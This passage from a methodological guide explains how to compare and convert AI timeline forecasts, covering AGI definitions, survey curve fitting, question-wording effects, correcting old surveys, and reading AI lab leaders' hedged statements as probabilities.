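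The rule applies to one person's or one group's beliefs. LEAP's experts gave a later date for an easier milestone than ESPAI's researchers gave for a harder one, but each group can still be consistent because the two groups disagree with each other.

Ranking AGI definitions by difficulty requires comparing their conditions one by one. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, places the XPT's "advanced AI" question between Metaculus's two questions. The XPT question has the same conversation, knowledge and programming tests as Metaculus's main question but no robot test, so 80,000 Hours is mistaken in listing the two as the same. However, the XPT question also requires the system to learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play, and Metaculus's main question doesn't. An AI could pass the robot test by building the model car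 and still fail at the game, so Hadshar's order is likely but not certain.

The order can also show that definitions don't explain a gap between forecasts. In October 2022, Metaculus users forecast 2040 for the question with the robot test, while the XPT superforecasters forecast 2060 for the one without it. Adjusting for the difference in definitions would widen this twenty-year gap.

The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI could arrive before or after LEAP's AGI. It requires greater skill, but it has no price limit and need not be on sale. A laboratory could therefore build it, at enormous running cost, before any system meets LEAP's definition.

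The most striking violation of logical order occurs within a single survey. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet in all three rounds, Grace and colleagues found that respondents forecast FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI.

| Survey | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
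| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Part of it could be a framing effect, where a question's wording changes the answer. Respondents may also see an occupation as more than its tasks. The questions also had different lead-ins. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then did the same for an occupation they thought would be among the last. Thinking about such a hard job to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

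In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives the HLMI date some support, but the calculation covers one research area at a time and ignores any speeding up of progress.

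The gap between the HLMI and FAOL medians isn't stable enough to convert one into the other. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI median barely changed, while the FAOL median shifted to a date 28 years later. Subtracting the 2022 gap of 104 years from the 2023 FAOL median would put HLMI in 2012.

It makes more sense to treat the HLMI and FAOL curves as two measures of almost the same belief. For 2047, the 2023 curves give a 50% chance of HLMI and, by linear interpolation between the published FAOL points, about a 15% chance of FAOL. An analyst who uses only HLMI is choosing the high end of that 15–50% range and should say so.

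### Adding a delay

When one milestone normally comes before another, an analyst can forecast the later one by adding a delay to the forecast for the earlier one. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, each simulated future has a date for the Automated Coder and a delay between then and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Halstead adjusted those delays by hand. Three-quarters of the futures got a maximum delay of two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI speeding up chip production. A quarter got a minimum of six months, to allow for research steps that nobody can speed up.

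The delay is itself uncertain, so it needs a probability curve of its own. As an invented example, suppose the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2036, and AGI follows after 1, 3 or 12 years, with each possibility equally likely. If the delay doesn't depend on the first date, there are nine equally likely dates for AGI:

| Automated Coder arrives | AGI after 1 year | AGI after 3 years | AGI after 12 years |
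|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2040 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2033 | 2042 |
| 2036 | 2037 | 2039 | 2048 |

The median of the nine AGI dates is 2037. Adding the median Automated Coder date, 2030, to the median delay, 3 years, gives 2033, but only four of the nine dates are that early. The sum of the medians is too early because both distributions stretch much further towards later dates and longer delays than towards earlier and shorter ones, and a long wait at either step is enough to make AGI late. Averages can be added, so the average coder date (2031.3) plus the average delay (5.3 years) equals the average of the nine dates (2036.7), apart from rounding.

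The answer changes if the two steps depend on each other. A shortage of chips might delay the Automated Coder and lengthen the wait from there to AGI. In the extreme case, the earliest coder date always goes with the shortest wait and the latest with the longest, so the possible AGI dates are 2029, 2033 and 2048. The median is then 2033 after all, but the chance of waiting until 2048 rises from one in nine to one in three. An analyst should therefore state whether the wait is assumed to be independent of the coder date.

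Metaculus has a question about such a delay, the number of months between a weakly general system and the first superintelligent AI. In mid-2026 the median date for the weakly general system was September 2027 and the median delay was 28 months. Adding the two gives January 2030, but the middle half of the delay forecast ran from about 8 to 117 months. Fitting a smooth curve to each forecast, and treating the two as independent, puts the median for superintelligence at about 2032. The forecasts also come from different crowds. About 1,800 people had forecast the date of the weakly general system, and only 357 had forecast the delay.

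Estimates of the delay between weaker and stronger systems go out of date quickly. In late October 2025, the median was October 2027 for Anthony's question, which covers the weaker system, and June 2033 for Metaculus's main question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. That gap of nearly six years had shrunk to a little over three by mid-2026, and by November 2026 the median for the Metaculus question had moved to April 2030. Adding the 2025 gap to a newer forecast for the weaker system would give a date years later than the crowd's own forecast for the stronger one.

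### Measuring the gap from people who answered both

The most reliable evidence for comparing two definitions comes from people who forecast both, because the gap can't then be due to differences between groups of forecasters. After the XPT ended, its organisers surveyed participants about several milestones. One was AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. Another was transformative AI, which the organisers defined by economic growth, as a year in which world output is at least 15% higher than in any earlier year. Hadshar reports the median answers.

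| Group | AGI by 2070 | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth of over 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on AI | 20% | 15% | 5% |

To use a measured gap between two definitions, an analyst can convert both probabilities to odds and divide one by the other. For superforecasters, the odds of transformative AI by 2070 are about 0.26 times the odds of AGI. If another source forecasts only AGI and gives it a 40% chance by 2070 (odds of 0.67), multiplying by 0.26 and converting back gives a 15% chance of transformative AI. With the experts' ratio of 0.57, the same 40% becomes 28%. The result depends heavily on which group's ratio the analyst uses, so the ratio should come from people who resemble the source.

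Some of the survey's participants also contradicted themselves. The survey treats transformative AI and growth of over 15% as the same event, so its probability by 2100 can't be lower than its probability by 2070. Yet all three groups gave a lower median for 2100, which couldn't have happened if every participant had answered consistently. The AI experts' median for 2100 was only a third of their median for 2070. Since two versions of one event produced a gap that large, a similar gap between two different events is weak evidence that participants think one is less likely.

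ESPAI doesn't provide this kind of evidence for HLMI and FAOL. Its 69-year gap is between the average curve from 1,714 answers about HLMI and the average curve from 774 answers about FAOL. A better test would be to ask the same respondents both questions in random order, then ask those who gave different dates to explain why.

### When to report milestones separately

Converting a date makes sense when two definitions differ in one or two conditions and there is evidence of how much those conditions change the date. Removing LEAP's price limit might be such a case, if panelists forecast AGI with and without it. Without that evidence, the analyst is making a new forecast and attributing it to someone else.

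A conversion can also be more uncertain than the date it starts from. The middle half of Metaculus's forecast for the delay from a weakly general system to superintelligence spans nine years, while the middle half of its forecast for the weakly general system's arrival spans about three. Giving both forecasts is more informative than giving one date that hides most of the uncertainty in the delay.

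Capability and use also need separate columns. On Metaculus, 28 forecasters expected about 40% of the US population to be employed five years after AGI, with a middle range from 18% to 56%. That is well below the recent level of around 60%, but far above zero. A date for AGI is therefore a poor estimate of when machines will do all the work, and a labour ministry would want both dates.

The choice of which event to forecast matters as much as the adjustment. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a comparison of possible events, argues against focusing on HLMI because the developments that deserve attention will come before it. It also considers the "point of no return", when people lose the ability to reduce the risks of AI. But that ability may fade gradually, and forecasting its loss depends on forecasting narrower events first.

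The sources in the table can sensibly be divided into three groups, covering coding and AI research, non-physical work, and all work. The first group includes the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher, the second includes LEAP's AGI and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the third includes HLMI and FAOL, with both medians shown. Metaculus's two questions test particular abilities, so they are best kept separate. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" could go under non-physical work or all work, depending on whether physical jobs count, and the analyst should state which reading the table uses.

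## Turning survey answers into probability curves

An ESPAI respondent gives only three points on a probability curve. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 150 years. Respondents type these numbers into text boxes and never see the curve that an analyst later draws from them.

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 survey in a 2024 AI Impacts publication, suggests using the raw answers directly for a narrow question, because the result then contains only what respondents said. An analyst needs a full curve to find the probability for a year that nobody asked about, or to combine answers given as years with answers given as probabilities. Comparing survey rounds also requires a curve, since "within 20 years" meant by 2042 in the 2022 survey and by 2043 in the 2023 survey.

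ESPAI's analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the probabilities, because averaging the years directly gives misleading results. In 2023 the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 457,000 years.

### Why a gamma curve misses one of three points

For each respondent, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times. The probability density x years after the survey is

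f(x) = x^(k−1) · e^(−x/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The probability curve F(x) is the area under f from zero to x. The shape k controls how the chance changes over time. When k is 1, the milestone is equally likely to arrive in each year, given that it hasn't arrived already. Above 1 that yearly chance starts near zero and grows, and below 1 it starts high and falls. The scale θ stretches the whole curve, so doubling θ doubles every date on it.

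Because θ stretches all the dates equally, only k affects the ratios between them. Chloe's 50% date is four times as far away as her 10% date, which requires a k of about 1.5. With that k, the 90% date is about 2.6 times as far away as the 50% date, so the curve reaches 90% after 53 years instead of her 150. A gamma curve through her 50% and 90% answers needs a k of about 0.4, and it reaches 10% after about four months instead of five years. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of her answers but will match all three only by chance.

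A curve fitted to two of the survey answers sometimes happens to pass close to the third. In the 2023 survey, the median answers for when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma curve through the last two reaches 10% after about five and a half years.

### Choosing the least bad curve

If no gamma curve matches all three answers, the analyst needs a rule for choosing the closest. Write p_i for the respondent's probability at point i and q_i for the curve's probability at the same point. Earlier ESPAI analyses minimised the squared error:

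Σ (p_i − q_i)²

Adamczewski argues for minimising the log loss instead:

−Σ [p_i · log(q_i) + (1 − p_i) · log(1 − q_i)]

The two rules give Chloe very different curves.

| | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma curve with least squared error | 10% | 50% | 99.95% |
| Gamma curve with least log loss | about 17% | about 40% | about 92% |

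Minimizing squared error gives a curve that fits two answers almost perfectly and the third badly. Squared error counts a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the curve, although going from 90% to 99.95% is a much larger change of opinion than going from 50% to 60%. Chloe gave a one-in-ten chance that HLMI would take more than 150 years, but on the fitted curve the chance is about one in 2,000. Log loss penalizes that error heavily, because log(1 − q) falls without limit as q approaches 1, so minimizing it gives a curve with moderate errors on all three answers.

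Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. When a gamma curve fitted badly, it usually matched two points and missed either the 10% or the 90% answer, but never the 50% answer. One respondent, like Chloe, gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which means odds 777 times as high. More than 15% of the squared-error fits were extremely poor.

A curve that can match all three answers is a better choice. Adamczewski found no argument for the gamma distribution in the earlier analyses and knew of no good one. The reanalysis uses "flexible" curves, which are smooth interpolations that pass exactly through every point. The method is proprietary, but the fitted curves for ESPAI are public. Analysts without access to the method can join the points with straight lines, as long as they state what they assume before the first point and after the last.

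The choice of fitting method makes little difference to the survey's overall result. Adamczewski found that the average of the individual curves hardly changed between the two fitting rules. Flexible curves had only slightly more effect, and other standard formulas, such as the Weibull distribution, also had little. This is probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski reports not fully understanding why the bad ones matter so little. Of the numerical choices in the reanalysis, only the rule for averaging the curves had a large effect.

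An analyst with over a thousand respondents can therefore use gamma curves with little worry. A single forecaster's curve has no others to average out a bad fit, which is how Epoch AI got its misleading 24% probability by 2030 for Karnofsky.

### The effect of the question's wording

The wording of the question changes the answers far more than the choice of curve does. These are the median 2023 answers for HLMI from the two halves of ESPAI's respondents:

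| Asked for years | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance answered 20. People asked for the chance within 20 years answered 30%, and their answers reached 50% only at 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so a difference between the two groups can't explain this gap. It also kept each respondent on the same wording throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

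The gap between the two groups remains after curve fitting. Grace and colleagues report that, counting from 2023, the average curve reaches 50% after 17 years (2040) for people who gave years and after 34 years (2057) for people who gave probabilities. The published median of 2047 combines both groups, although their dates for the same event are 17 years apart.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys show the same effect, and so do questions about particular jobs. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could replace shop assistants by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among respondents who were instead asked for the year when that chance would reach 50%, only about 15% answered 2043 or later.

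Nobody has established why this happens. One possibility is that a list of 10, 20 and 40 years encourages people to spread their probabilities across it, including people who would otherwise have put nearly all their probability in the first decade. Another is that people can only name the year of a 90% chance if they think the milestone is at least 90% likely to arrive eventually. Someone who sees a 30% chance that HLMI never comes has no such year to name, but can still give a probability for 40 years from now.

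Grace and colleagues treat the effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, since a harmless change of wording shouldn't move a well-founded estimate by decades. They cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included example odds of unlikely events.

Averaging the two halves is reasonable because there is no evidence that either wording gives more accurate dates, but the analyst should report 2040 and 2057 alongside the combined 2047. When comparing ESPAI with another source, it is better to use the half that answered the same kind of question. LEAP publishes its AGI dates as years for fixed probabilities, so the half that gave 2040 is the closer match, although the two milestones still differ.

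### Forecasts that assume AGI will arrive

A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the possibility that AGI never comes. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that included a "never" box. Of 170 respondents, 7 ticked it when asked for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and 28 ticked it for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages and published medians of 2040 and 2075. Counting "never" as later than any year would hardly change the first median but would push the second later, by adding 28 answers to the late end.

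In its 2026 AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance and the year separately. To get an overall curve, multiply the two answers:

F(t) = P × G(t)

P is the chance that most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and G(t) is the chance that they agree by year t, given that they agree before 2100. The median expert put P at 80%.

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
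|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is therefore the year in which G reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% point (2050) and the 75% point (2065), so linear interpolation gives about 2057. Quoting 2050 beside an unconditional median from another source makes the experts' forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

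The result is sensitive to P. If P were 60%, the same division would put the overall median in the year when G reaches 83%, well after 2065. If P were below 50%, there would be no median before 2100. The overall curve also stops at 80%, because the question didn't separate AGI after 2100 from AGI that never comes, so the curve gives no 90% date.

For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 40% by 2047. If their answers spread out after the median as the experts' did, their overall median would be about 2054, but the two groups' answers may have spread differently.

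This calculation also mixes answers from different people. The 80%, 2039, 2050 and 2065 are separate medians, and possibly no panelist gave all four. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 20% chance of coming before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 30%, 50% and 90% chance of coming by 2050, respectively. Their overall chances by 2050 are 30%, 40% and 18%, so the median is 30%. Multiplying the median of the first answers (80%) by the median of the second (50%) gives 40% instead.

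The shortcut is exact if panelists rank in the same order on both questions, so that whoever is most confident in AGI also expects it soonest. That is plausible, but an analyst who has the individual answers should check it. It is safer to convert each panelist's answers into a curve and then combine the curves.

Using medians also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter 30%. The LEAP curve above describes a typical panelist's uncertainty, while ESPAI's average curve also includes the disagreement between respondents. A wider ESPAI curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that individual respondents are less sure.

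### Correcting for a survey's age

The 2023 ESPAI curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. It is now December 2026 and HLMI hasn't arrived, so almost all of that 10% is on years that have passed. The correction used earlier for the Samotsvety forecast, written as a formula, is:

F*(t) = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

With F(now) at 10%, the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 50% to 40/90, or 44%, and the chance by 2031 falls from 20% to 11%. The new median is the year in which the original curve reaches 55%. A straight line between the original curve's 50% point in 2047 and its 80% point in 2110 gives 2057. The real curve flattens as it rises, so the new median is probably a few years earlier, in the mid-2050s.

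The correction can only move dates later. When applied to an average curve, it also gives less weight to respondents who expected HLMI early, because they put more probability on the years that have passed. Some of them may have been right that AI would advance quickly and wrong only about the last steps.

Repeating a survey tests whether the correction works. The median date for HLMI in the 2022 survey was 2060. Fourteen months later, the correction would have moved it to about 2061, because only a small part of the curve's probability fell within those months. The median in the 2023 survey was instead 2047.

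Grace and colleagues checked whether this shift was real. They invited authors from more venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the full sample. Among respondents who gave years, a statistical test found about a 1 in 10,000 chance of so large a difference arising by luck. The result also doesn't depend on the wording, because even the half whose wording produced later forecasts expected HLMI in 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both halves combined in 2022.

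The same result appears more weakly between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, where the HLMI median moved one year earlier, although the correction would have moved it later. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the 2022 survey used the same wording and definition of an expert, but only about 6% of its respondents had also answered in 2016. These surveys therefore track the opinion of the field and can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

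The median ESPAI forecast for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. These medians also count against Müller and Bostrom's remark that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever someone asks. Because the forecast horizon has shrunk, an analyst can't update an old ESPAI survey by simply adding the years that have passed to its forecast date.

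The trend towards earlier dates is clear only from 2022 onwards. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, and the median for FAOL also moved later between 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year.

More recent evidence points the same way. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites ESPAI's December 2024 round, in which the median date for AI solving a long-standing problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that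 the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Previously, the team member with the earliest timeline had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They are a small team forecasting a narrower milestone, so their revision supports only the direction of the shift.

The evidence therefore supports moving an old ESPAI date earlier, not later, but it doesn't show by how much. The HLMI median moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and extending that trend would put it at about 2012 by now, a year that has already passed. The best correction is a newer survey, so an analyst should start from the answers to the one AI Impacts ran in 2024. Where only an old survey exists, it makes sense to print its curve unchanged with the survey date, and to present the corrected curve as what the respondents would believe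 if all they had learned since was that the milestone hasn't arrived.

The correction is right for Davidson's semi-informative priors model, because the model updates on little except the passing of years without AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* gives the model's central estimate as an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, conditional on AGI not having arrived when Davidson made the estimate. An analyst should therefore remove only the probability for the years since then.

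## Turning lab leaders' statements into probability curves

The head of an AI company usually gives one date and a verb, such as "could" or "expect". To compare that with the three points an ESPAI respondent gives on a probability curve, an analyst has to decide what probability the verb stands for and how widely to spread the curve around the date.

### Finding the original words

Hedges often disappear when people repeat a forecast. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay gave 2026 only as the earliest date for powerful AI. On 6 March 2025, in its advice to the White House on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a summary of that advice on its website, Anthropic changed the wording to "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company turned an earliest date into an expected one while citing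 the same essay by Amodei.

Reporters sometimes present targets as predictions. In October 2025, OpenAI's leaders announced two goals on a livestream. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described them as an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information called the same goals a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

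The milestone can change too. Harvey took the 2028 researcher to be an AI that handles entire research projects alone, and Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that works under human supervision, which is an easier goal.

The table quotes seven statements from the companies. The last two come from the document Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that document.

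| Date | Source | Words | Milestone | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI | Earliest date |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic | "will be built during this Administration" | Powerful AI | Forecast |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, website | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI | Forecast |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI | "we have now reached the goal" | Automated research intern | Target, declared met |
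| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI | "making strong progress toward" it "by March of 2028" | Automated AI researcher | Target |
| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic, quoted by Zinner | "may imminently meet" | Doubled pace of AI progress | Share-sale filing |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, quoted by Zinner | "based on what we expect from future models" | Doubled pace of AI progress | Share-sale filing |

### What a reader can infer from each kind

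Someone who forecasts an event by a given date must think it more likely than not to happen by then, so their median falls on or before that date. It is harder to tell how far above 50% they would put the chance. Anthropic's advice to the White House contains both an earliest date and an unhedged "will". Taken literally, these could mean a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 90% chance by January 2029, when the administration's term ends. On a curve through those points, the 75% date is only about one and a half times as far away as the 25% date, compared with three times for LEAP's experts. Anthropic may have been that much surer than the panel, but the "will" comes in the opening of an appeal for government action, where writers tend to leave out hedges, so it is safer to read it as "probably".

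An earliest date suggests only that the speaker sees a real but fairly small chance of powerful AI by then. Someone with a median of 2028 and someone with a median of 2040 could both honestly say that powerful AI could come as early as late 2026.

A target shows what a company is trying to do and will spend money on. OpenAI would be unlikely to announce a date it thought impossible, so it probably sees more than a tiny chance of meeting its target by March 2028. But it doesn't give a probability, and some companies set targets they expect to meet while others set them to stretch their staff. OpenAI also promises to slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, and it had already paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. The target date therefore applies only if safety problems cause no long delay.

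Legal liability makes a statement more reliable, but only on the points the company commits to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) falls under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers of the shares sue over materially false or misleading statements. In the first version, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research.

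That threshold can be met in two ways, which are easy to confuse in a headline. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, and Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to this. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. Anthropic's policy counts either an observed or an expected doubling, and the company relied on an expected one.

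As Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't give a date, the size of the acceleration or the models it had in mind. The claim was still a small step beyond existing measurements. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the same report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

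A reader can infer that Anthropic's management believes a doubling has begun or is close, and was willing to defend that belief in court. This is evidence about speed, so it can't produce a probability curve for AGI by itself, but it can change a forecast that assumes a steady pace. If a forecaster thinks AGI is eight years away at the baseline rate, a lasting doubling would make it four. This adjustment would be a mistake for the AI Futures Project's dates, because its model already includes AI speeding up research.

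The law also encourages companies to mention risks, because they can be sued for leaving out a danger that later happens, and there is little risk in listing one that never does. "May imminently meet", taken alone, is therefore closer to an earliest date than to a forecast.

### How people understand "likely" and "could"

Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, learned in 1951 how differently people can interpret such words. His office had told policymakers that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds that meant and was jolted to hear 65 to 35, because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20%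 to 80%.

Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%. He accepted "likely" and "we believe" as synonyms for "probable". He kept "possible", "could", "may" and "might" off the scale and reserved them for events whose odds the writer couldn't estimate. Under that rule, "could emerge as soon as late 2026" doesn't express a probability.

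The CIA's David Wark later tested how far intelligence staff agreed on what such words meant. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, who chose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers lay within ten points of the most common one.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Consensus? |
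|---|---|---|---|
| Will | 100% | 91% | Yes |
| Likely | 70% | 83% | Yes |
| Expect | 80% | 64% | No |
| Believe | 70% | 55% | No |
| Could | 50% | 60% | No |

The 50% for "could" is misleading. Wark recorded each range as its midpoint, so an analyst who thought the word covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as saying 50%. Respondents also disagreed about what "next few years" means, and only a third gave the most common answer, two to five years.

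Even "likely" has several official definitions. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO. American intelligence agencies use 55–80%.

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and give the lowest, best and highest probability they thought was intended. Only 8% of people without the IPCC's scale gave a range for "likely" that fitted it, compared with 16% of those who could look at the scale whenever they wanted. Readers' estimates were consistently too close to 50%. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements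 around the world*, found the same tendency across 24 countries and 17 languages.

These results suggest that an analyst's first impression of a leader's "likely" may be too low. Kent's reader inferred lower odds than Kent intended, Wark's policy officers tended to give lower figures than the analysts who write intelligence reports, and the IPCC's readers inferred less certainty than the IPCC intended. Readers don't always give low figures, though. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found in *Verbal probabilities* that 924 members of the public put "likely" at 73–75% on average, compared with 54% in one of Budescu's studies.

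Some professionals also mean less by "likely" than their readers assume. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. Avalanches are rare on any one slope, so even a 10% chance may seem high to a forecaster. A company head who calls AGI "likely" within two years might similarly mean that it is much more likely than most people think.

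### Coding a statement

For each statement, the analyst should first record the milestone, the date, the hedge and any condition. For OpenAI's target, the milestone is an automated AI researcher, which belongs with forecasts of coding and AI research rather than forecasts of AGI. The date is the end of March 2028, almost 19 months after OpenAI published the statement. The only hedge is "strong progress toward", and the condition is that OpenAI doesn't slow down for safety.

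The analyst then chooses the probability that the leader's words most likely imply for that date, along with an early and a late reading to show the uncertainty. The late reading gives the date a lower probability, which shifts the rest of the curve later.

A single point doesn't fix a curve, so the analyst also has to choose a spread. A convenient formula is

p / (1 − p) = (x / m)^b

where p is the chance that the milestone arrives within x years, m is the number of years to the median, and b sets the spread. A larger b gives a narrower curve. Leaders almost never reveal their spread, so it has to come from someone else. Counting from 2026, LEAP's experts put the 25% date for AGI 13 years away and the 75% date 39 years away, a ratio of three, which corresponds to b = 2. Their dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and their overall curve is wider, so it is worth repeating the calculation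 with b = 1. That makes the 75% date nine times as far away as the 25% date.

The table gives starting ranges, and the last column shows the median as a multiple of the time until the named date when b is 2. For example, if the named date is two years away, a multiple of 3 puts the median six years away.

| Wording | Late reading | Early reading | Median, as a multiple of the time to the named date |
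|---|---|---|---|
| "Will arrive by" | 70% | 95% | 0.65 to 0.23 |
| "We expect it by" | 60% | 80% | 0.82 to 0.50 |
| "Likely by" | 60% | 85% | 0.82 to 0.42 |
| Company target | 10% | 50% | 3 to 1 |
| "Could come as early as" | 10% | 25% | 3 to 1.7 |

The surveys of verbal probabilities support the ranges for "expect" and "likely". The 70% for "will" allows for forceful writing. The ranges for earliest dates and targets are judgements, because no study has measured what lab leaders mean by them.

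The range for targets is partly based on Todd's finding that events company leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching a target 19 months away by the same factor is a guess. On the early reading, OpenAI's target is exactly its median, so the chance is 50% by the end of March 2028. On the late reading, the work takes three times as long, so the median moves to May 2031 and, with b = 2, the chance by the end of March 2028 falls to 10%. The chance by the end of 2035 is 97% on the early reading and 80% on the late one.

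Some leaders give a range instead of a date, such as two to five years, which 80,000 Hours turned into a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. That figure follows if the range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, because two years from January 2025 is the end of 2026. If the range instead runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the chance reaches 25% in mid-2027. The median is early 2028 in both cases, so the choice matters little here.

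### "Likely by 2028", worked both ways

Suppose a company head says on 31 December 2026 that AGI is "likely by 2028", meaning by the end of that year, two years away. If "likely" means 60%, the odds are 1.5, so with b = 2 the median is 2 / √1.5, or about 1.6 years away. If it means 85%, the odds are 5.7 and the median is 0.84 years away.

| "Likely" means | Spread | Median date | Chance by the end of 2035 |
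|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | b = 2 | August 2028 | 97% |
| 85% | b = 2 | November 2027 | 99% |
| 60% | b = 1 (wider) | April 2028 | 87% |
| 85% | b = 1 (wider) | May 2027 | 96% |

The choice between 60% and 85% moves the median by nine to twelve months. It changes the probability of AGI by 2035 by two percentage points with the narrower spread and nine with the wider one. Both effects are small compared with the decades between this speaker's forecast and those of LEAP's experts. The wider spread makes the median earlier because it puts more probability on both very short and very long waits, and the median already falls before the named date.

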